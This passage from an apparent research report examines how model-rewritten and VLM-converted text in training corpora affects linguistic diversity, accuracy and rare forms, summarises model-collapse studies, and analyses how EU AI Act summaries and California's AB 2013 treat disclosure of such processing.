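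### Style and vocabulary

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed close to the original, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is identical. But the differences between writers shrank, even though the prompts asked for only light changes, such as better grammar or clarity. The variance of a score for text complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and the model.

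A high similarity score also says little about names. Changing "Cathrine" to "Catherine" would barely move it.

The effect on vocabulary seems smaller. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of tokens than Common Crawl. The range of topics and phrasing may shrink more. Yu and Xiong sorted 500 documents into eight groups by meaning. Only 42% of the untrained generator's rewrites were in the same group as their source, compared with 99% after training. The untrained generator's text was also more predictable to a language model and lacked the unusual passages found in the originals.

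The evidence on dialect is indirect. A generator prompted to write Wikipedia-style English is being told to replace dialect with standard forms, so little dialect should remain if it follows the prompt well.

### Useful text can be wrong

Benchmark scores often don't reveal that a model was trained on inaccurate text. Models trained on SmolLM2's math text scored higher than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though only 57% of the equations in SmolLM2's outputs were correct, compared with 79% for Qwen 3, and 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits. One published "math problem" is a question about who the architect Paul Revere Williams was, and its solution is a short biography.

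*Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten pages to a 7-billion-parameter model's training text raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 23.4% to 26.6%, and its score on a set of knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%. This is good evidence that rewriting doesn't make a model broadly less truthful. But these tests mostly ask about widely known facts, which appear in many documents, so an error in one document does little damage.

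The 2026 experiment by Yu and Xiong points the other way. They trained a model with 400 million parameters on 0.8 billion tokens of web text. Repeating that text gave a score of 46.8, and training on fresh web text instead gave 51.2. Adding faithful rewrites of the same limited text brought the score to 50.3, which closed 79% of the gap:

(50.3 − 46.8) / (51.2 − 46.8) ≈ 79%

Without the reward for faithfulness, the score was 48.5, which closed 39% of the gap. Unfaithful rewriting still helped, but only about half as much. Removing the reward for good prose hurt more, with only 26% of the gap closed. Faithfulness seems to matter for training, but a model can gain from text that gets many things wrong.

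### From rephrased pages to converted ones

A rephraser changes nearly every sentence, while olmOCR-2 got about 0.4% of the words wrong on the ordinary English pages in FaithC4. Not all of those errors were plausible rewrites. If a model can train on thoroughly rephrased text without losing general ability, it can probably train on converted text too. This is consistent with the comparison of olmOCR and Grobid, in which olmOCR's text did at least as well.

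Experiments with lighter editing also support it. In the RePro paper, Yu and Xiong compared a Wikipedia-style rewrite with ProX, a method in which a model writes small programs that delete or normalize parts of a page. They mixed each kind of text half and half with originals. These are the average scores:

| Size of trained model | Originals only | With ProX edits | With Wikipedia-style rewrites |
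|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 19.6 | 19.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

Light edits gave a small gain at every model size, but the full rewrite did worse than the original text in the two larger models. ProX is an imperfect stand-in for a converter, because an editing program that mostly deletes text is unlikely to invent a surname.

The large gains from rephrasing don't carry over to document conversion. They came from cleaning up bad web pages and from turning prose into tables, problems and questions, whereas a converter that works correctly keeps a report as a report. The recommended shares of 30% or 60% don't apply either, because a developer can only set the share of rewritten text if it is labeled.

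A more important difference is that conversion always replaces the original, while most of the successful rephrasing experiments kept human text in the mix. Rewritten text did less well alone. Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in their hospital notes. Rewritten notes lost detail when they replaced the originals, but adding them to the originals nearly tripled the score for rare diagnosis codes, from 0.036 to 0.104. The runs on rephrased text alone are the closer comparison to conversion, because the corpus gets only the VLM's version of the newsletter.

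This matters most for facts that appear only once. If a rephraser changes "Cathrine" to "Catherine" and the corpus also keeps the original page, the model sees the right spelling half the time. If a converter makes the change and no other document mentions the surveyor, the model sees only the wrong spelling. Neither an average loss nor a test of well-known facts would show the difference.

The error rates measured for rephrasing are far too high to use as estimates for ordinary transcription, where the model is supposed to copy every word. The kinds of error may be more similar, since rephrasers and converters have both invented names to fill gaps and tend to replace unusual wording with more common wording.

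The numbers apply more directly where a conversion pipeline has a model compose text. A chart description restates a picture in the model's own words, much as a rephraser restates a page. A text-only refiner like the one the Qwen Team used can also rephrase a paragraph it was meant to repair, especially if the model is small and the passage is long. Even Mistral, the better of the two generators in the fact check, lost about a fifth of the facts in the hospital notes.

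## Model collapse experiments and how far they apply to converted documents

Most rephrasing experiments cover a single round of rewriting, but the best-known warning about synthetic text concerns many rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the output of another, then a third on the output of the second, and so on. By the ninth generation the text was nonsense. The paper made "model collapse" a common worry about AI. Converted documents also contain some model output, which raises the question of whether they could cause the same decline.

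### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. The predictions formed a new dataset of the same size as the original, and they fine-tuned the next generation on it. They repeated this procedure through generation 9 and ran the whole experiment five times.

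The experiments measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The starting model scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the increase was minor. The setup that kept some original articles also trained for ten passes over the data, while the other trained for five.

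One test prompt was about medieval church towers. Generation 0 continued it with a muddled but relevant passage about church architecture. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Penalizing repetition made the models worse, doubling their perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The output about jackrabbits is an example of late collapse. Early collapse is harder to notice, because a model that has lost old spellings and unusual surnames can still write good prose.

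### Why variety shrinks

Some of this decline would happen even with a perfect training method, because each generation of models learns from a finite sample.

Suppose the lengths of eels follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of 60 cm and a variance of 100, so the standard deviation is 10 cm. The "model" consists of just these two numbers. Each generation draws ten lengths from the previous model, calculates their mean *m*, and estimates the variance as

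s² = Σ(x − m)² / (10 − 1)

The next generation draws ten lengths from a normal distribution with the new mean and variance. Dividing by 9 instead of 10 makes the estimate correct on average, so the variance might seem likely to stay near 100. But the errors multiply. If one estimate is 50% too high and the next is 50% too low, the result is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. With ten eels, each generation typically has about 0.891 times the variance of the one before:

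typical variance after n generations ≈ 100 × 0.891ⁿ

| Generation | Typical variance | Standard deviation | Eels more than 20 cm from the model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 cm | 4.6% |
| 10 | 32 | 5.6 cm | 0.04% |
| 20 | 10 | 3.2 cm | Less than one in a billion |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.6 cm | Practically none |

The very long and very short eels disappear first. The mean also drifts, typically by about 3 cm in the first generation, and nothing pulls it back to 60 cm.

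Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance reaches zero in the long run for any fixed sample size. Ott (2025) proves similar results in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, and shows that keeping the old data or making the dataset grow fast enough prevents collapse.

Variance can take many generations to disappear, however. With *M* eels per generation, each generation typically loses roughly 1/*M* of the variance, so 1,000 eels would take about 2,300 generations to lose 90% of it. A corpus has trillions of tokens, so it would seem to lose variance far more slowly.

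It's less reassuring for rare words, because even a huge corpus has only a few examples of each. If a word makes up a share *q* of the text, the chance that it's missing from a new sample of *M* words is

(1 − q)^M

A word expected to occur once in a training sample has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single generation. If each model can produce only words that were in its training sample, a word that has disappeared never comes back.

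### Keeping the old data

The *Nature* experiment's first setup threw away all the real text after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, since new text on the web usually joins the old text instead of replacing it. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories, and each generation wrote a new collection of the same size. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the existing ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

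They also explained the difference with a simpler model, linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each generation has *T* examples, and the numbers to predict contain random noise with variance σ². For the case in which new data replaces old, they took a formula from *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024):

error with replacement = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

error with accumulation = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

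The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its starting value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, the data from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so each new generation's noise has less influence than the last.

This proof assumes that there are more examples than inputs and that nobody deletes the original data. If the dataset grows at the same rate but is entirely synthetic, the error keeps rising, though only about as fast as the logarithm of *n*. A bounded error can still include some loss of rare content. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data preserved the main differences between people but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

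### A small share that never averages out

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They found that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, in a single round of training. Their setting is also linear regression, with a share *p* of synthetic examples. When the number of examples *n* is much larger than the number of inputs *d*, the error is approximately

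σ²d/n + p²c²

Here c² measures how much the relationship in the synthetic data differs from the real one. Only the first term shrinks as the training set grows. If *d* = 100, σ² = 1, c² = 1 and 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data hardly matters. At a million examples the two terms are equal, and beyond that more data brings little improvement.

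Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean an error that grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean an error that stops falling as the training set grows. Because the definitions differ, both results can be true of the same corpus.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of children's stories and synthetic versions of them. Synthetic text slowed the improvement that came from more training data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually, but this is a prediction from their theory.

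Their definition of synthetic data covers any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, so it would include text from a parser that merges columns. For conversion, the useful distinction is between the two terms of the formula. Random misreadings behave like noise, which a large corpus averages out. A converter that makes the same wrong change every time adds to the second term, and converting more documents with it doesn't reduce that error.

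### Checking the output

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this filtering over many rounds of training in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated badly without a filter, but with one they became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

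In their theory, again for linear regression, a verifier accepts or rejects each synthetic example based on how well it fits the verifier's estimate of the truth. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the model moves toward the verifier's estimate. If that estimate is biased, the early gains level off and can reverse.

If a text-only filter favors standard spelling, repeated filtering would push a corpus toward that spelling. A verifier that compares the text with the page image would instead push the corpus toward the text on the page.

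### The claim about a single data point

In June 2026, the technology site Tom's Guide reported that tiny amounts of human data might stop AI from degrading itself. The article, *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026), is based on a study published in *Physical Review Letters* on May 14. The matching preprint is *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025).

The study is about exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the normal distribution. In each round, the researchers draw *M* data points from the current model, add *m* points from outside, and refit the model. With *m* = 0 and ordinary fitting, the model collapses. In their examples, one outside point per round prevents this, however large *M* is.

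One outside point per round can matter even among a million others, because its influence adds up faster than the random error does. With *M* points per round, the random error in each round is about 1/√M. These errors partly cancel, so after *M* rounds they add up to about √M × 1/√M = 1. The outside point has an influence of only 1/*M* per round, but it always pulls toward the truth, so after *M* rounds its influence is also about M × 1/M = 1. The two therefore stay in balance for any *M*.

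A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. Suppose the model describes how many eels enter a trap each night, and the true average is 2. For counts like this, the researchers' equations imply that with one outside point per round, the model's average keeps varying around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and is outside the range from 1 to 3 about 30% of the time. With 100 outside points per round, the standard deviation falls to 0.1.

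King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), states that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but according to the preprint, the result depends on the model and on the outside data. The announcement also presents prior knowledge as an alternative to outside data, but in the preprint's example with counts, the prior alone does not prevent collapse, and the average still goes to zero. The announcement does mention that these models are much simpler than language models.

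Other work gives less encouraging answers about small amounts of real data:

- *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that one output eventually dominates if each generation samples at a low temperature, even with limited outside data in every round. Low temperature favors likely outputs every time, so its effect doesn't cancel out as random error does.
- *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from earlier evidence that small, fixed proportions of human data aren't enough for generative models, and looks for a mathematical bound on how much they need.
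- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) takes a more hopeful view and argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions and standards of success. For example, a model can avoid total collapse and still lose most of its rare words. No one had seen model collapse in a deployed AI system when Live Science covered the study in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*.

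### A simple model of conversion

Conversion differs from all of these loops because the converter receives an image of the page it has to transcribe, and it copies most of the words. In the *Nature* experiment, the model had to predict 64 tokens it wasn't shown.

Let *f* be the share of a corpus made up of some rare form, such as the newsletter's "plentie". Suppose the converter copies each word with probability 1 − *e* and otherwise draws one from its language prior, which produces the rare form with probability *g*. After one conversion, the share is

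f₁ = (1 − e)f + eg

What happens next depends on the source. If every new generation of converters goes back to the original page, this formula applies each time, and the tenth generation does no more damage than the first. If each generation instead converts the previous one's output, the share after *n* rounds is

fₙ = g + (1 − e)ⁿ(f − g)

It moves steadily toward *g*, which is close to zero for a form that the prior rarely produces. The table shows how much of the rare form remains when *g* is zero.

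| Chance of replacing the rare form | Original page each time | Chain of 10 conversions | Chain of 50 conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |
| 2.8% | 97.2% | 75% | 24% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

The first rate is olmOCR-2's overall error rate on ordinary English pages in FaithC4, and the second is the share of scrambled words that it restored. The third is close to the rate at which Qwen3-VL-4B restored short scrambled words. Scrambled words are only a rough stand-in for old spellings. The overall error rate is probably too low for rare forms, since a language prior is most likely to override words it gives a low probability.

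The prior can also change over time. If developers build the next converter from a language model trained on converted text, "plentie" will appear less often in its training data, and *g* will fall. This does little harm when the original page is available, because the converter still copies the form with probability 1 − *e* even if *g* drops to zero. That probability falls if *e* rises, which could happen if a model that was never trained on a form is more likely to correct it. In a chain, *f* and *g* can fall together until the form is gone.

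Even so, the corpus gets only the converted text, without the original, so this differs from the safe case that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied. Converting from the original page stops errors from building up, but the errors made in conversion stay in the text.

*How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest theory to document conversion. Its method keeps most of a human text and uses a language model to redraw some of the tokens. In a linear regression model of this process, the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. The result requires later rounds to make fewer and fewer edits. Without this condition, each round could redraw everything, which would be the same as replacing the data.

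Zhu and colleagues' method and a converter both change only a few tokens, but they change different ones. Zhu and colleagues redraw only tokens to which the model gives a probability of at least 99%. In "no man need goe hungrie", their method would leave "goe" and "hungrie" alone, because the model would have given those spellings a lower probability. Silent rewriting changes exactly such words. They designed the method to protect the long tail of unusual text, which they found missing from a large synthetic corpus, so its success can't show that the tail survives conversion.

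### What happens when models rewrite the same text repeatedly

Researchers have tested long chains of translation and paraphrase. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts from one model to the next. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran such chains for 100 rounds and checked the texts for factual accuracy.

In the main experiments, models of 7 to 9 billion parameters repeatedly translated short English texts into another language and back. In one news item, which was translated through Thai, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version from round 10, a bus was fined $50,000 because of a large rock. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after hitting a rock, and there had been an explosion.

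Mohamed and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure the share of claims in each version that the original supported. With Llama 3.1 8B and news articles, this share fell about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. In the most complicated chain, which used two models and passed through four languages in each round, the share was down to 5.4% by round 10 and 4% at round 100, so nearly all of the loss happened in the first 10 rounds.

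They also instructed models to paraphrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving the full meaning. The wording changed quickly. Accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after 100 rounds.

In their experiments, stricter prompts and lower temperatures each preserved more of the facts, which is especially relevant to converters. Translation through French at a temperature close to zero lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilized, while at a temperature of 1 it kept getting worse.

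Transcription should drift much less than translation, since the model only has to copy, but the effect of temperature probably carries over. In the earlier example, a converter gives "Cathrine" a probability of 60% and "Catherine" 40%. If each round's output is printed and converted again, "Cathrine" has less than a 1% chance of surviving ten rounds at a temperature of 0.8, and about an 84% chance at 0.1. Once a converter writes "Catherine", the page and the prior both favor that spelling, so later rounds are very unlikely to change it back.

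This also shows a weakness in the simple model, which treats each round as an independent chance of error. At a low temperature, a converter that copies a clear word correctly once will usually do so again, and one that is more likely to produce the wrong spelling will change it in the first round. Most of the loss then comes early, and the chain stabilizes sooner than in the table.

A fixed model that repeatedly rewrites a text at low temperature soon stops changing it. Low temperature has the opposite effect when each generation trains a new model, which then learns from less varied examples. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1 when synthetic data replaced the old data.

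### Shared errors and the loss of rare forms

Long chains of conversion are probably uncommon. Qwen3's PDFs went through only two models, though a publisher might print a digitized book that someone later scans again. A more common problem is that new PDFs contain text a model wrote in the first place. A perfect converter would copy that text exactly, so any risk of collapse comes from the document's author rather than its conversion.

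For documents that people wrote, one conversion is enough to lose a rare form completely if the errors are correlated. Suppose "Cathrine Wardlow" appears in five documents, and a converter has a 10% chance of changing the name. If each document is an independent chance, all five will be wrong only once in 100,000 cases:

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

If the converter treats the name the same way every time, all five will be wrong in one case in ten. The average error rate is 10% either way, so a benchmark wouldn't show the difference. In practice, converters fall in between, because fonts, scan quality and the surrounding words vary.

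Using another converter doesn't necessarily make the errors independent. olmOCR and RolmOCR were both trained on the same GPT-4o transcriptions and may share some of GPT-4o's errors. Two tools with different training are more likely to transcribe "Cathrine" differently, which would at least show that someone should check the page.

This kind of loss resembles early collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026), which describes a method for detecting synthetic training data, notes that theoretical work on collapse predicts that the tail of the distribution is cut off rather than thinned evenly. Correlated conversion errors could similarly remove some rare forms from the corpus entirely while preserving others everywhere. The paper also notes that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabeled corpus is affected.

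For conversion, the evidence better supports a limited but lasting loss, in which unusual names and spellings become rarer and many documents share the same mistakes, than runaway collapse. Runaway collapse requires each generation of models to learn mainly from the previous one's output, with too little original material to correct it, but most conversion starts from a page that already exists.

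That limit holds only if the original pages remain available, as the Slovene national library's PDFs did for the GaMS3 team. If an archive discards its scans after conversion, any later model can work only from the converted text, which becomes the first in a chain of model outputs, each made from the one before.

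## Disclosure laws: the EU training-data summary and California's AB 2013

Model-written text in a corpus usually has no label, so outsiders depend on the developer to report it. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish information about their training data since August 2, 2025, and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has done so since January 1, 2026. Both laws cover synthetic data and data processing, but neither mentions models that transcribe documents.

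### The EU form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as GPT and Gemini, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Providers, including those of open-source models, must use the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's accompanying *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) quotes the Act's preamble, under which a summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than "technically detailed".

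Most of the form is a list of sources. A provider has to identify every large public dataset, with a link if there is one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used. If the provider crawled web pages itself, it has to describe its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Text that the provider digitized from paper goes under "other sources". These entries all describe where the data came from, and a provider can complete them without explaining how it turned a page into text.

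Synthetic data has its own section, 2.5, which covers training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", particularly distillation. The provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data and describe any others. But the section excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and the Commission gives "text descriptions of images" as one example of enrichment.

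The form also has a part called "Data processing aspects". Its mandatory items cover only copyright holders' opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Providers can describe other processing in an optional box.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, with a few exemptions, such as systems solely for security or for operating aircraft. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022. The developer has to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that addresses twelve items. Two matter here, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), part of an archive of AI legislation:

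- **Item 9, processing:** whether the developer did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification" of its datasets, and for what purpose.
- **Item 12, synthetic data:** whether the system's development used synthetic data generation. The law defines this as a process that starts from existing "seed data" and produces "artificial data" that share some of its statistical properties.

A developer may explain why it needed synthetic data, but it doesn't have to.

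### Three kinds of converted text

Suppose a developer converts the eel newsletter from the first section. A VLM transcribes the page, a model describes the bar chart, and a text-only model refines the chronicle paragraph. The table gives the most natural reading of each law, though a regulator or court could disagree.

| Text | EU form | California, item 9 | California, item 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
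| Page transcribed by a VLM | Arguable, probably not required | Required in general terms | Arguable, probably not required |
| Figure described by a model | Not required | Required in general terms | Arguable |
| Paragraph refined by a model | Not required for cleaning, arguable for rewording | Required in general terms | Arguable, with a stronger case for rewording |

Pages transcribed by a vision-language model (VLM) are the hardest case under the EU form. A language model that trains on them is training on another model's outputs. Transcription is also hard to call cleaning, because a scan has no text to clean until a model produces it. But under the Commission's instructions, "filtering and pre-processing" a collection doesn't create a new dataset to disclose, and transcription looks more like pre-processing than distillation. A provider that left the transcriptions out would probably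 have the better argument.

The chart description is easier to classify, because the Commission's exclusion explicitly names text descriptions of images. It seems unreasonable to require disclosure just because the exclusion presents such descriptions as metadata, while in a text-only corpus the description becomes part of the document. The result is odd, since the chart description is the only part of the newsletter that the model wrote entirely.

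How the form classifies the refined paragraph depends on what counts as cleaning. Fixing "rivcr" clearly does. Turning the chronicle's sentence into modern English is closer to rephrasing, which developers themselves usually call synthetic data. The form sets no threshold between cleaning and rephrasing, such as a share of changed words.

California's item 9 is broader, because the words "any" and "other modification" cover all three texts. But the developer has to disclose only whether it processed the data and why, so it can leave out which model it used and how much text the model changed.

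Item 9 also covers only processing "by the developer", so it doesn't clearly require a developer that downloads FinePDFs to disclose the conversion Hugging Face did. The EU form can instead miss conversion that the provider does itself. A provider that relies heavily on FinePDFs has to identify it, and a reader who follows the link will learn about RolmOCR from Hugging Face's dataset card. But a provider that extracts the same PDFs from Common Crawl itself can argue that it only has to list Common Crawl.

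Item 12 of AB 2013 adds little information about converted text. Its definition fits a refined paragraph better than a transcription, because a faithful copy of a page is hardly "artificial data". Even if the definition were read broadly enough to cover both, the developer gives one answer for the whole system, so a developer that used synthetic textbooks would already answer yes, whether or not its converted PDFs counted. In the EU, counting them could add information, because the provider would have to identify or describe the converter.

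In an EU summary for Qwen3, Alibaba would have to cover the synthesized text under section 2.5, but it could probably leave out the trillions of tokens of refined PDF text by counting the refinement as cleaning. Alibaba released Qwen3 before August 2025, so any summary it has to publish isn't due until August 2027.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. Its one sentence on item 12 confirms the use of synthetic data. For item 9, OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" to improve its models' performance and accuracy. That could mean OCR, captioning, rewriting or deleting duplicates. The answer may still satisfy item 9, which covers whether and why a developer processed the data.

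Other California statements may look similar. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many developers to model theirs on the ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI gives more detail in its EU summary for its newest major model, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data and mentions specialized models that fill gaps in particular languages, tasks and formats. Three other details are relevant to conversion:

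- The most important crawled domains include "document-hosting and sharing services", which presumably hold many PDFs.
- The training data includes "text-bearing images". These could be scanned pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether a model turned them into text.
- Audio and video appear partly as transcripts and captions. Speech-recognition models may have written many of them, but OpenAI doesn't identify the writers.

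The processing steps that OpenAI lists are mainly filtering and removing duplicates. It put "N/A" in the optional box for other processing.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is similar. Google names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data and adds that it "may use" fine-tuned internal models and models that aren't general-purpose. An OCR model could be one of the latter, but Google doesn't describe what these models do. Under other sources, it lists datasets that it acquires or generates in its business operations, a description too vague to show whether they include scanned books. Google left the optional processing box empty.

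Neither company mentions OCR, captioning by a model or model rewriting in these documents. They may still use these methods, because the EU form lets a provider omit most such work.

Anthropic published an EU summary for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), in July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries, and its *Claude Opus 5* criticizes Anthropic's for not listing the models that generated synthetic data. The form specifically requires this information, unlike the omitted information about OCR.

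AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives separate grades for transparency and usefulness. Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Two small models from Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, have an A+ for both. Full summaries are therefore possible, though they are easier for a company that trains on open data and has less to keep secret.

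### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could begin enforcing the duty on August 2, 2026. It can request corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million:

€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million

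The office checks whether a provider has completed the form properly, not whether the provider trained on a particular work. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If information about an older model no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the provider can leave it out and justify the omission.

Providers were slow to comply. A summary is due when a model goes on the EU market, but Google dated the first version of its Gemini 3 Pro summary July 2, 2026, more than seven months after it released the model in November 2025. The digital-rights group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the brief data descriptions OpenAI, Google and Mistral published with new models in 2025 were far less detailed than the form requires.

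Enforcement seems to have prompted more publication. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review dated August 7, found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By early December the tracker listed 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. It also listed 46 models that AIAL believes need a summary but for which it found none. That list includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, which daVinci-LLM's developers used to refine text. According to the tracker, the AI Office is investigating compliance.

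The Commission has said it will review the form in light of experience. OpenAI's September 2026 summary still has the same sections as the 2025 version.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and that the state's justice department has requested money for that work.

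Elon Musk's xAI sued over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. It argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, is too vague, and takes property by destroying the value of trade secrets. xAI has still posted a statement that names broad categories of data.

On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI's trade-secret claim failed at this stage because the company hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough. PPC Land reported that xAI hadn't shown, for example, that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive.

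The speech claim was closer. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely tailored to it. Bernal treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which gets a less demanding test. MLex (2026) reported that he still found xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though not a likelihood.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18, 2026. It hadn't published a decision by November 28. The appeal is only about whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions could remain open after the court rules. In the meantime, developers still have to publish their statements.

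### How much detail is reasonable?

Developers' main argument for brief disclosures is that detailed ones would help competitors. In its request to block AB 2013, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give rivals a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI later argued that even a partial list of sources could help competitors decide what data to collect. The Commission accepts part of this reasoning. In its notice, it presents the form as a compromise that protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It asks for limited detail partly to avoid unnecessary burdens on smaller companies.

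A second argument for excluding cleaning is that if synthetic data included all text that a model had transcribed or corrected, almost every large developer might answer yes, and readers couldn't tell a corpus of scanned books from one full of invented textbooks. The exclusion keeps section 2.5 focused on distillation. AB 2013's author seems to have had a similarly narrow definition in mind. In TCAI's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*, she describes synthetic data as something developers use "to fill gaps in data sources".

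Supporters of disclosure reply that secrecy claims need limits. Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets shouldn't be a "blanket justification" for withholding information about training data when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. California told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases and limitations might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, argues in a brief supporting the state that users need this information to make informed decisions (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A weak point in the state's argument is where the power to demand information would end, which Judge Danielle Forrest asked its lawyer at the hearing.

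How much a disclosure about document conversion would help competitors depends on how specific it is. A prompt, a fine-tuned converter or a set of filters may take months to develop, and a competitor could copy it. Using a VLM to read PDFs is hardly a secret, since Alibaba, Ai2 and SK Telecom have all published that they did so for their own models. An approximate number of converted tokens reveals a little more, but the Qwen Team gave one, and the EU form already requires companies to report the total amount of text within a broad range.

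The burden should also be small for text that a developer converts itself, because its software has to track which files go to which tool. It is larger for text the developer gets from others. A newspaper that licenses its archive may have no record of which program digitized each decade, in which case the developer can't report it. The form could allow "unknown" for such text, as it already does for the collection dates of public datasets.

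The Commission's goals give it a reason to ask providers about converted text. Copyright holders mainly need to know whether a provider used their work, so the spelling of the converted copy matters little to them. But the notice also lists helping researchers evaluate a model's limitations and helping other companies assess the diversity of its data. Someone studying how a model handles old spellings or rare surnames would benefit from knowing that a VLM had transcribed most of its historical text. A separate line for transcribed, described and refined text, with broad ranges like those the form uses for size, would show this without mixing it with distillation or revealing a prompt.

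## Provenance records for converted text

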